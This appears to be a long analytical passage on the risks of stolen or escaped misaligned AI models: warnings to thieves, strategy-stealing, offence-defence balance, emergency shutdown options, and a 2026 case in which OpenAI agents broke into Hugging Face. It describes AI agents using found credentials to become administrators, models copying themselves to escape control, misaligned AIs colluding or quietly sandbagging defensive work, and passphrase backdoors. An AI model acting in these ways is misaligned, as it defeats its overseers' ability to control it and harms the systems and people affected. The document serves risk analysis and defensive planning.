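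Rivalry makes this worse. A state that is behind gains more from a stolen model, which raises B. If it also expects its rival to build something just as dangerous, it will think its own restraint prevents little harm. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people. American officials are under similar pressure. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

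Banerjee expects some thieves to train away a model's refusals so they can use it for mass surveillance or weapons. Doing so also makes the model more dangerous if another thief steals it. Any hidden aims may remain in every version that the holder adapts for another ministry or company. China's framework covers a similar problem with openly published models, whose defects can spread to the systems that users build on them. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it essentially just calls for better assessment of such defects.

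Even a holder who tries to isolate the model can fail. Anthropic's October filing describes hacking tests in which four models got into the real systems of outside organisations. According to IBTimes UK, an outside testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. The sessions involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but a misaligned model with the same connection could have used those hours to copy itself elsewhere.

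Banerjee imagines activists who steal weights and publish them because they believe AI should be open. He thinks this is very unlikely unless attacking computer systems becomes far easier than defending them, and says he would worry more about states then. That priority is sensible for most purposes, but a state would at least try to keep the files secret, while successful activists would make them public immediately. An employee who shared the activists' beliefs might not need to hack anything, because he would already have access.

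An escaped model has no holder with an interest in controlling it. It may have its own reasons to hide, since people who found a copy could study it, retrain it or learn how to stop it. But it would be hiding to carry on with its plans, so its secrecy wouldn't protect anyone else.

### Could the victim warn the thief?

If the problem is that the thief doesn't know the model is misaligned, a company that discovers the misalignment after the theft might be able to fix that by telling him. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, so the company has a reason to warn him and he has a reason to listen.

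The company would want the thief to stop using the model even if nothing were wrong with it. He knows this, so a warning without evidence will not change his mind much. If he would stop only at a 5% probability of catastrophe, and the warning raises his estimate from 2% to 4%, he will keep using the model.

The company could make its warning more credible by accepting a loss that a liar would want to avoid, such as withdrawing the model from its own customers and researchers. This would work best if the company had no repaired version ready. If it had already trained the unwanted aims away, it would naturally keep selling the repaired model under the same name, and the thief might conclude that nothing had been wrong with the original.

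The company could also describe a situation in which the model misbehaves and invite the thief to test it on his copy, which has the same weights. He doesn't have to trust the company to believe what he sees on his own machines. But a thief who knows that developers can plant hidden reactions, such as a response to a secret passphrase, may suspect that the company trained the model to behave alarmingly in exactly this situation to frighten thieves. He would find the demonstration more convincing if the misbehaviour appeared in many ordinary situations, but then he might well have noticed it already. Misalignment that appears only under rare conditions is hard for the developer to find and would also be hard to prove to a thief.

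A demonstration could also backfire. The thief might train the model until it stopped misbehaving in the situation he had been shown, then decide he had solved the problem. The training might have removed the unwanted aim or only taught the model to hide it better.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning would reveal to customers and investors that the company trained a dangerous model and then lost it. It may also reveal how the company or an intelligence agency learned of the theft. OpenAI kept quiet about a 2023 break-in even though the hacker never reached its models. A company that doesn't know about the theft can't warn the thief directly, but it can publish what it has found for anyone who might have a copy. Software companies do much the same when they announce security flaws. The thief can also act on a public notice without admitting to the theft.

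States may soon have a private way to warn each other about a dangerous model. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, though the details were still open when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. American officials could use such a channel to describe a danger without accusing anyone, and Chinese officials could switch a model off without admitting that they had it. But Chinese officials might not believe the message. In the days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on chips and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. They might well see a request to shut down their best model as one more attempt to slow China down.

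A warning is most useful if it arrives before the thief depends on the model. After six months, the model may have written much of his software and helped train its own replacement. Even if he fully believes the warning, he then has to check everything the model has worked on, and he will be tempted to keep it running because he may have nothing else good enough to do the checking.

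## Would aligned systems with more resources win?

The fourth objection is that even if the holder doesn't contain the stolen model, everyone else would win against it because they would start with far more resources, provided that their own models are aligned. AI companies and governments own most of the world's AI chips. They can also hire people, buy equipment and call the police, while a criminal group or an escaped model has to hide. Their models would probably also be newer than the stolen one.

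### Copying the rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, set out the best-known version of this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group is also as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much influence as the AI. Together, the groups would keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future, on average.

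The strategy-stealing argument works only if a group of people with the same resources as the AI can match whatever it does. If the AI gets rich by designing chips, for example, an aligned AI can design chips for one of the groups, whose members can decide later how to use the money. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If he had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible.

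Christiano did not claim that the assumption always holds. In the post and the discussion under it, he made it depend on several conditions:

- People know how to align AI, and aligned systems are about as capable as misaligned ones.
- The aligned systems know as well as the rival does which resources are worth having. Christiano hoped to achieve this by training each system on the judgements of an even more capable one.
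- People stay in control of whatever their systems acquire for them.
- People care about the long run. Those who don't will have less influence over it, though Christiano thought that this would give misaligned AI only a one-time advantage.
- People don't give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Anyone who steals a misaligned model and deploys it breaks the last condition, so the rival's share may grow with every customer or ministry that uses the model.

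Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that an AI which defers to people will respect their mistakes. A misaligned rival can follow a plan that no human understands, and people can't copy a plan they would never approve. Christiano replied that people needn't approve every step. They could ask an AI to make them money and ensure that they stay in control of it. But he acknowledged that users can't always tell whether they are in control, so they have to rely on the AI to get that right. The argument therefore depends on systems being aligned well enough for people to trust them with plans they can't check.

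### What safety costs

Stein-Perlman claimed that almost nothing else matters if critical models leak. One reply was that if safety is cheap enough, reasonable companies can compete with rogue AIs for power and hope to keep roughly the share they start with. People in the field call the cost of safety the safety tax. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, summarises an economic model in which each developer divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it beat its rivals.

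Suppose the defenders have 99% of the world's AI compute and a stolen model has 1%. Safety measures take up 10% of the defenders' compute, perhaps for monitoring their own systems, and none of the stolen model's. Of every 100 units of compute, the defenders then have 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 left for useful work and the stolen model has 1, so the stolen model's share of all useful work is 1 ÷ 90.1, or about 1.1%. Even if safety took up 90% of the defenders' compute, the stolen model's share would be only about 9%.

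Safety measures could put the defenders at a greater disadvantage if they slowed the defenders' growth. If the rival's resources grew by 50% a year and the defenders' by 45%, the defenders would still have 70 times as much as the rival after ten years, and the rival would need more than 130 years to catch up.

Growth may not be this steady. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that exponential growth at equal rates preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth increases the leader's advantage. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore helps the defenders as long as they lead. In his worst case, somebody discovers how to make a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold increase in compute, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. A rival with 1% of the compute is unlikely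 to make that discovery first, but if it did, the defenders' 99:1 advantage would offer little protection.

### When destroying is cheaper than protecting

The contest in the example so far is over market share, but a misaligned model may be able to do enormous harm without outcompeting anyone. Defenders then can't protect people by copying its strategy, for example by releasing a second pathogen after it releases one.

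The outcome in such cases depends on the offence-defence balance, or how much work it takes to stop an attack compared with carrying it out. Let k be the number of units of useful work the defenders need to stop an attack that takes the rival one unit. If the rival uses its single unit on attacks, the defenders, who have 89.1 units, can stop them as long as k is below 89.1.

That assumes the defenders spend all their compute on defence. Most of the world's compute does ordinary work, and its owners will want that work to continue. If the defenders spend only 5% of their compute on defence, they get 99 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 4.5 units of useful work, and the attack succeeds whenever k is above 4.5. The 99:1 advantage therefore helps much less if people don't take the attack seriously beforehand.

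Nobody knows what k is, and it varies by type of attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defenders often have to protect many targets while an attacker has to succeed at only one. If a saboteur could choose any of 1,000 waterworks, and guarding each one took as many resources as attacking it, k would be 1,000. But some defences are easy to copy. One patch can protect every computer that runs the same program, so k may be below 1 for a flaw that somebody has already found.

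The same analysis states what it calls the single domain theorem. If the attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, the whole defence fails however strong it is elsewhere. Buterin has argued that an attacker's advantage in one domain isn't fatal by itself, because other domains can compensate. Cannons made castles nearly useless, but he doubts that warfare as a whole now favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. The two claims are compatible. Cannons couldn't end civilisation, so other defences had time to develop, but a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not leave that time.

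A capable attacker can also choose how to attack. As *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out, a superintelligence wouldn't attack with nanotechnology if defending against it turned out to be easier. So the defenders' average advantage across all kinds of attack matters less than how they fare against the kind they are least able to stop.

### Does more investment help the defenders?

Both sides will have better tools as AI improves, and it isn't obvious which of them benefits. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in ground invasions and hacking, rising investment by both attacker and defender first favours the attacker and later the defender.

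In their model of hacking, a computer system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and fixes them. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed, which on average number A × (1 − D/N). The table shows this average for a system with 100 flaws when both sides find equally many.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
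|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more to use. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly every flaw and leaves little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so completing it much more than doubles the protection.

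The formula also shows that much richer defenders, who find 99 flaws for every one the attacker finds, are still vulnerable for most of the time it takes to find them all. When they have found 495 of a system's 1,000 flaws and the attacker has found 5, he can use about 2.5 on average. When they have found 891 and he has found 9, he can still use about one, which may be all he needs. His expected number falls to 0.1 only when they have found 990.

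The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws to the software, but programmers write new code every day, so the defenders must find flaws faster than new ones appear. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. That is likely after a theft, because the developer still has the original AI. The developer can use it to search the software that the stolen copy might attack, and fix the flaws it finds.

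More investment doesn't help defenders in every domain. It helps them in this way only if a fully protected point is nearly safe and the defender can eventually protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its missile, then on average 2 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100. A defender can't easily surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

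They left pathogen attacks for future work. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen will probably never cover them all. But measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as filtering the air, could leave the defender with much less to cover.

### Byrnes's case against relying on good AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, is much less hopeful. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that powerful good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the full range of human abilities) would fail in many scenarios to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems with the powers they need, and the good systems may lack resources. The only reliable defence may be to prevent bad systems from being created. He doubts that better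 cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

Attack could be easier partly because an attacker can combine methods. In an online discussion, one participant imagined a misaligned AI that releases a pathogen, bombs the factories that make protective equipment and shuts down the power grid so that nobody can organise a response. He also doubted that aligned AI would remove every delay in such a response. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days, but people still had to test it, manufacture it and agree on how to use it. Another participant replied that many people would isolate themselves, that armies would protect food and water, and that few methods could reliably kill even a small percentage of humanity. But they were arguing about extinction, and a pandemic that killed 5% of people would still be an irreversible catastrophe.

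The problem of trust is harder to dismiss. To protect a country's military drones, power stations or nuclear early-warning systems, an AI may need full access to the computers that control them. Generals would rightly hesitate to give any AI such access, because if it turned out to be misaligned, they would have given an enemy control of their weapons. The stolen model doesn't need anyone's trust to attack the same systems. While officials spend months deciding whether to let an AI protect the grid, the defenders' extra compute does nothing to protect it.

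Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares possible roles for a defensive AI. A private security AI may protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them. A police AI can act only on its own territory, and only after someone breaks the law. An army's AI may act abroad, but the other country may treat that as an act of war, and an intelligence service's operations carry a similar risk if discovered. The misaligned model can break into any server it can reach and hire people with stolen money. However, the defenders have lawful income, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

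These legal limits matter most if a foreign state holds the stolen model. The police can raid a criminal's server room, but a government that wants to shut down a rival's military data centre has to persuade the rival or attack it.

Responsible companies may not want to use the powers they have. In the online discussion, the first participant imagined that Google DeepMind builds an aligned AGI a year before Meta builds a misaligned one. DeepMind's AGI proposes to improve itself to work out how to destroy the world and then how to prevent that. The managers think this sounds insane and tell it to go back to cancer research, and a few months later Meta's AGI kills everyone. Carl Shulman, another participant, was more optimistic about what a head start could achieve. He thought an aligned AGI could expand its industry in space, without violating any country's territory, until it had enough technology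 and military equipment to neutralise attacks.

Byrnes considers three drastic remedies. Somebody could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI. People could rely on friendly AGIs that they can't correct or switch off, so that human hesitation doesn't hold them back. Or governments could build a gigantic defence system after a catastrophe convinced them they needed it. He thinks all three are unlikely because safe and sufficiently powerful systems are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use AI aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself end in disaster.

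The first remedy comes too late for a stolen model, because the model already exists. Defenders would have to reach every computer that might run it, possibly including secret military ones. To use the remedy of an uncorrectable guardian, people who have just lost control of one AI would have to give up control of another.

Byrnes's argument is more convincing when many groups have dangerous AI than when there is a single stolen copy. If one state holds the model and guards it well, defenders face one opponent and know what the model can do because they built it. If the model then leaked to hundreds of groups, any one of which might be reckless, the situation would be much closer to the one he has in mind.

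### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario about the next few years of AI. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains the trust of companies and governments. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and kills nearly everyone within hours. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

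Buterin's best example is airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4. If people learned immediately that they were infected and stayed at home, it might fall by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system could add a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. Without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 brings this down to 1 or below, which would end an outbreak, but dividing by 10 leaves it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. These figures are guesses, and few buildings have the measures they assume, but the measures don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance.

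Buterin expects defence to win eventually in computer security. He argues that if good tools for finding flaws are widely available, developers will use them before releasing their programs, leaving attackers none to find. He admits that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws at first, which is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. He supports his forecast with a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this evidence is weak because an AI research tool compiled it for him. He also wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and helps them resist manipulation. Politicians, civil servants and some company staff would need it most urgently.

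Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position from attacking. Deterrence would probably work less well on a stolen model, which may have no such position to lose and has reason to act before it falls behind.

Buterin also says his defences work only if the misaligned AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. A stolen copy would find it much harder to break these conditions than Consensus-1 would, because it falls behind and has powerful opponents, while Consensus-1 is the strongest AI in the world and has government backing. So Buterin's argument applies more strongly to theft than to the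 scenario he was answering.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) writes that a rival's aligned AI could foil any particular attack, but fears that it would still lose if it were six months behind. France, for example, could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to the robot armies that the misaligned AI Consensus-1 had built in the US and China. This reply is weaker in the case of theft, because the defenders would normally be months ahead and the stolen copy has no army unless a state gives it one. Kokotajlo also allows that it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are not.

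Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, made an objection that applies equally to theft. If defensive AI always stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid-19 hadn't led to large investments in preventing the next disaster. Buterin's filters may well work, but they protect people only in buildings where somebody has paid to install them. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, noted that installing such equipment widely takes years. He meant that a six-month delay in developing it would matter little, but the slow installation also means that most of the equipment wouldn't be in place if a model were stolen next year.

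### Would the defenders' systems be aligned?

The most doubtful premise is that the newer systems will be aligned. Kokotajlo's main answer to Buterin is that in the catastrophic ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The leading company wrongly believes it has solved the problem, and its main rival, which raced just as hard, makes the same mistake. That leaves no trustworthy AI to put on people's phones or beside their ministers.

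A stolen model's misalignment is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes it less likely that developers will build the aligned successors the objection relies on to deal with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, in which case 60% of models turn out misaligned, and an 80% chance that it is easy, in which case 5% do. The chance that a given model is misaligned is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%. If that model turns out to be misaligned, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 20% to 75%, and the chance that the next model is misaligned rises from 16% to about 46%.

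The strength of that evidence depends on what caused the misalignment. If the developer finds one faulty set of training data and removes it, the next model may be fine. But if the model's aims came from methods that every company uses, changing developers won't help either. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Kokotajlo's post that even thousands of leading companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

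Misaligned successors would change the ratio in the 99:1 example. The defenders legally own 99 units of compute, but if the systems running on them are misaligned, people may not control what those units do. If only 2% of that compute ran systems that secretly worked with the stolen copy, the copy's side would have about 3 units instead of 1. If half of it did, the copy's side would have slightly more than the defenders.

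A stolen copy and a misaligned successor might not work together. Their goals may be quite different, and a copy with 1% of the compute has little to offer a successor that runs on much more. But the copy is free from its developer's monitoring, so it could do things outside the developer's systems that the successor can't do inside them. Lukas Finnveden, also replying to Buterin, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained.

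Davidson asked why the AIs wouldn't make a deal with people instead. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others, and people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible, while an AI that plans to seize power by lying is a risky partner. Finnveden thought such deals were worth trying, but he put the chance that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources below 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson noted that a smaller offer might be enough for an AI that gains little from additional resources. Finnveden added that once AIs reach some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge which of several AIs accusing each other was telling the truth.

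A misaligned successor could also help the stolen copy without contacting it. Demski suggested that AIs could fail to produce a defence that would get in their way, or produce a poor version. Davidson proposed asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own 50, and becoming suspicious if the AI has missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade anyone, because people disagree about which defences are best. An AI could therefore work hard on many impressive defences and neglect the one that mattered, and most of its overseers would see only a difference of opinion.

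Some defences don't require people to trust the AI that helped design them. Engineers can measure how well a filter cleans the air, and a small, well-understood program can check a mathematical proof that software lacks a certain kind of flaw. Defenders could also use older or weaker models that they have reason to trust, although these may be no better than the stolen one. These approaches work best for defences that people can build and test before an attack. Once an attack begins, defenders have to notice it and respond within minutes across thousands of systems. People are too slow to do that, so they would have to give the job to an AI that they can't fully check.

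## Can a leaked model be found and removed in practice?

Defenders can act directly against a stolen model, for example through a police raid, only if they know where it is, and a copy that nobody is running produces no activity to detect. Investigators might trace it through an informant, a record of the original theft or an odd customer at a company that rents out chips. They may also detect a running copy if it attacks something. Until then, the developer may not know that a copy exists.

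### Containing a model and getting rid of it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a rogue AI into two steps. The first, containment, cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The second, neutralisation, gets rid of the AI, and has to come before anyone restores the networks and power, because otherwise the AI can start again from wherever it survived.

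Neutralisation is probably the harder step. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across many people's phones and computers, leaving behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments seem to be lifting their emergency measures. He concedes that a model spread out like this would run very slowly. A human thief could much more simply keep the weights on a disconnected hard drive.

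The more copies there are, the less likely defenders are to find them all. Suppose they have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy (an invented and generous figure). The chance of finding all of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if there are ten copies, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, if there are 500.

Gruetzemacher's surest remedy is to keep the containment measures in place indefinitely, or to replace all the networks and computers. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the AI had already brought humanity close to ruin. Replacing the computers also wouldn't work against the thief with the hard drive, who could plug the drive into one of the new ones.

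The best time to act is early, when an escaped model may be very capable but still depend on a few machines that somebody could identify and switch off. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window and expects it to be short. Drastic measures are hard to justify that early, though. He proposes that governments cut networks or power only if the AI would otherwise do about as much damage as the cut itself. This rule is sensible, but a model could avoid a shutdown by doing little visible damage while it spreads.

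### Emergency measures with worldwide reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, asks what the United States could do if it missed this window. He assumes a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work globally and that the US might take alone at short notice.

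The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

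The attack would also take many warheads. One explosion produces more than three quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

Vermeer lists four things that would all have to be true for such an attack to make sense:

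- The pulses do enough damage to the electronics that the AI depends on.
- The US has enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight the AI.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The third looks especially doubtful for stolen weights, because a disconnected drive in a basement would probably survive the pulse. The pulse would also leave the people searching for the drive without electricity.

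Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and Vermeer examines three ways to do it. Networks find routes to each other by announcing which addresses they can reach. One way would be for the companies that own the internet's backbone to withdraw all their announcements at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably foreign.

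The US has more influence over the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the US, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep their own copies of directory entries, so it might take a day for most lookups to fail if the root servers were shut down. A capable AI could also do without the directory, which exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers.

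The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, far too many to disable quickly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could travel over satellites, smaller exchanges and the private links that big companies have built.

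All three methods would do serious harm to finance, public safety and anything else that relies on the internet. At best, they would contain the AI, and people would then have to organise the search for it without the internet. A shutdown also would not stop a model that a foreign state runs in an isolated building.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue. It would have to be good at breaking into computers, able to beat an opponent that adapts, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because strict limits on the hunter's actions could cause it to lose to an unrestricted rogue.

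The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, though, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue would have to rely on machines it had broken into. This is the argument about better-resourced defenders applied to a search, and it depends on the rogue having little computing power. A state that runs a stolen model in its own data centre gives it plenty of computing power and a guarded building. Extra computing power also doesn't help anyone find a copy on a disconnected drive. And a hunter that searched private computers around the world would be breaking into the property of millions of innocent people, many in countries that hadn't agreed to the search.

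Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that even combining them might not be enough. Governments should therefore plan and coordinate beforehand, and above all prevent such a crisis.

His conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread everywhere. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and expects them to be better whenever somebody can identify the target. Such measures might well be possible after a theft if the developer notices within days and defenders decide quickly, at least when the thief isn't a state.

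### What officials found missing

RAND has also tested how officials might decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

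In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, a week later, investigators have found that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, and the agents are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

The participants struggled most with deciding whom to blame, because the right response to one culprit ruled out the right response to another. They wanted to mobilise forces to deter China around Taiwan if it was responsible, but they wanted its immediate help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. They could agree on a few steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

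A stolen model would make it even harder to establish who was responsible for an attack. Even if investigators proved which model carried it out, they would still have to find out whether the thief ordered it, whether the model acted alone, or whether a second thief had taken a copy from the first. The developer would also be an obvious suspect, since it runs the same model.

In the second half, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the agents had spread so far. They wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government knew which machines existed or could reach the companies that made them. They also wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, means of communication that the AI hadn't compromised, and a back channel to China set up beforehand. In two of the runs, they discussed what to ask of the public. Some suggested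 that civilians might destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this can't show whether any of these measures would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and chose to have the AI spread widely within a week. It is better evidence about preparation. People with years of government experience looked for plans and tools they expected to have and didn't find them.

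*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps. Governments and companies have no common list of warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Detection relies on pre-release tests and monitoring by the developer. Neither covers a stolen copy, since nobody tests it again and the developer can't see what it does. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

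### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders faced a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to a test of their hacking abilities. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

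The warnings had begun much earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI staff had noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the internet. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alert a month later, and that the staff on duty then decided the test could continue. The later dates in this table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

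| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI staff have noticed models reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the test continues |
| 9 July | First recorded action of the break-in |
| 13 July | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were involved |
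| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down the family of research models mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts exposed the intruder. The company then had AI agents read the log of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

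Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company then used GLM-5.2, the open model that CAISI had judged to be six months behind the frontier, on its own machines. So for part of the response, the defenders had a weaker model than the attacker, although far more powerful ones existed and their owners would presumably have wanted to help. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. Defenders ought to arrange such access before an attack, because a thief can run a stolen copy without anyone's permission.

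The agents were hard to remove. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that they found a new way in whenever defenders closed one. They had also scattered harmless code from hacking exercises through Hugging Face's systems, and staff struggled to tell it from malicious code. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes how staff rebuilt every machine they had doubts about, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure.

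Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, when a different model in a separate test came across key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. Stopping an intruder doesn't remove what it has hidden or stolen, and another model can find and use that material later.

Still, Hugging Face got the intruder out without knowing whose model it was or where it was running. OpenAI provided the explanation five days after the announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists the measures that worked as replacing passwords and keys on a large scale, rebuilding machines from clean copies, and using AI to reconstruct what had happened. A company could do all of this against a stolen model too, so the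 incident is moderately encouraging about removing a model from one place.

It is much weaker evidence about removing the model itself. OpenAI owned the machines running its models, so it could switch them off once it understood what had happened. It also moved the remaining files into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. Nobody could do that to weights on a thief's computer. Even on its own systems, OpenAI found another version six days after it had shut down the rest.

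The models also weren't trying to survive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). It was looking for test answers and did so somewhat cautiously. A misaligned model that had planned its escape would have had more reason to hide. For instance, the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and a model trying to stay undetected might have tried to use them to interfere with that tool.

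Some of the evidence points the other way, since both companies were unprepared for such an attack and others can now learn from them. But OpenAI took eleven days from the first recorded action to suspect its own models, even though it had their logs and had seen warnings since May. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have no logs of what the copy was doing.

### What an off switch can reach

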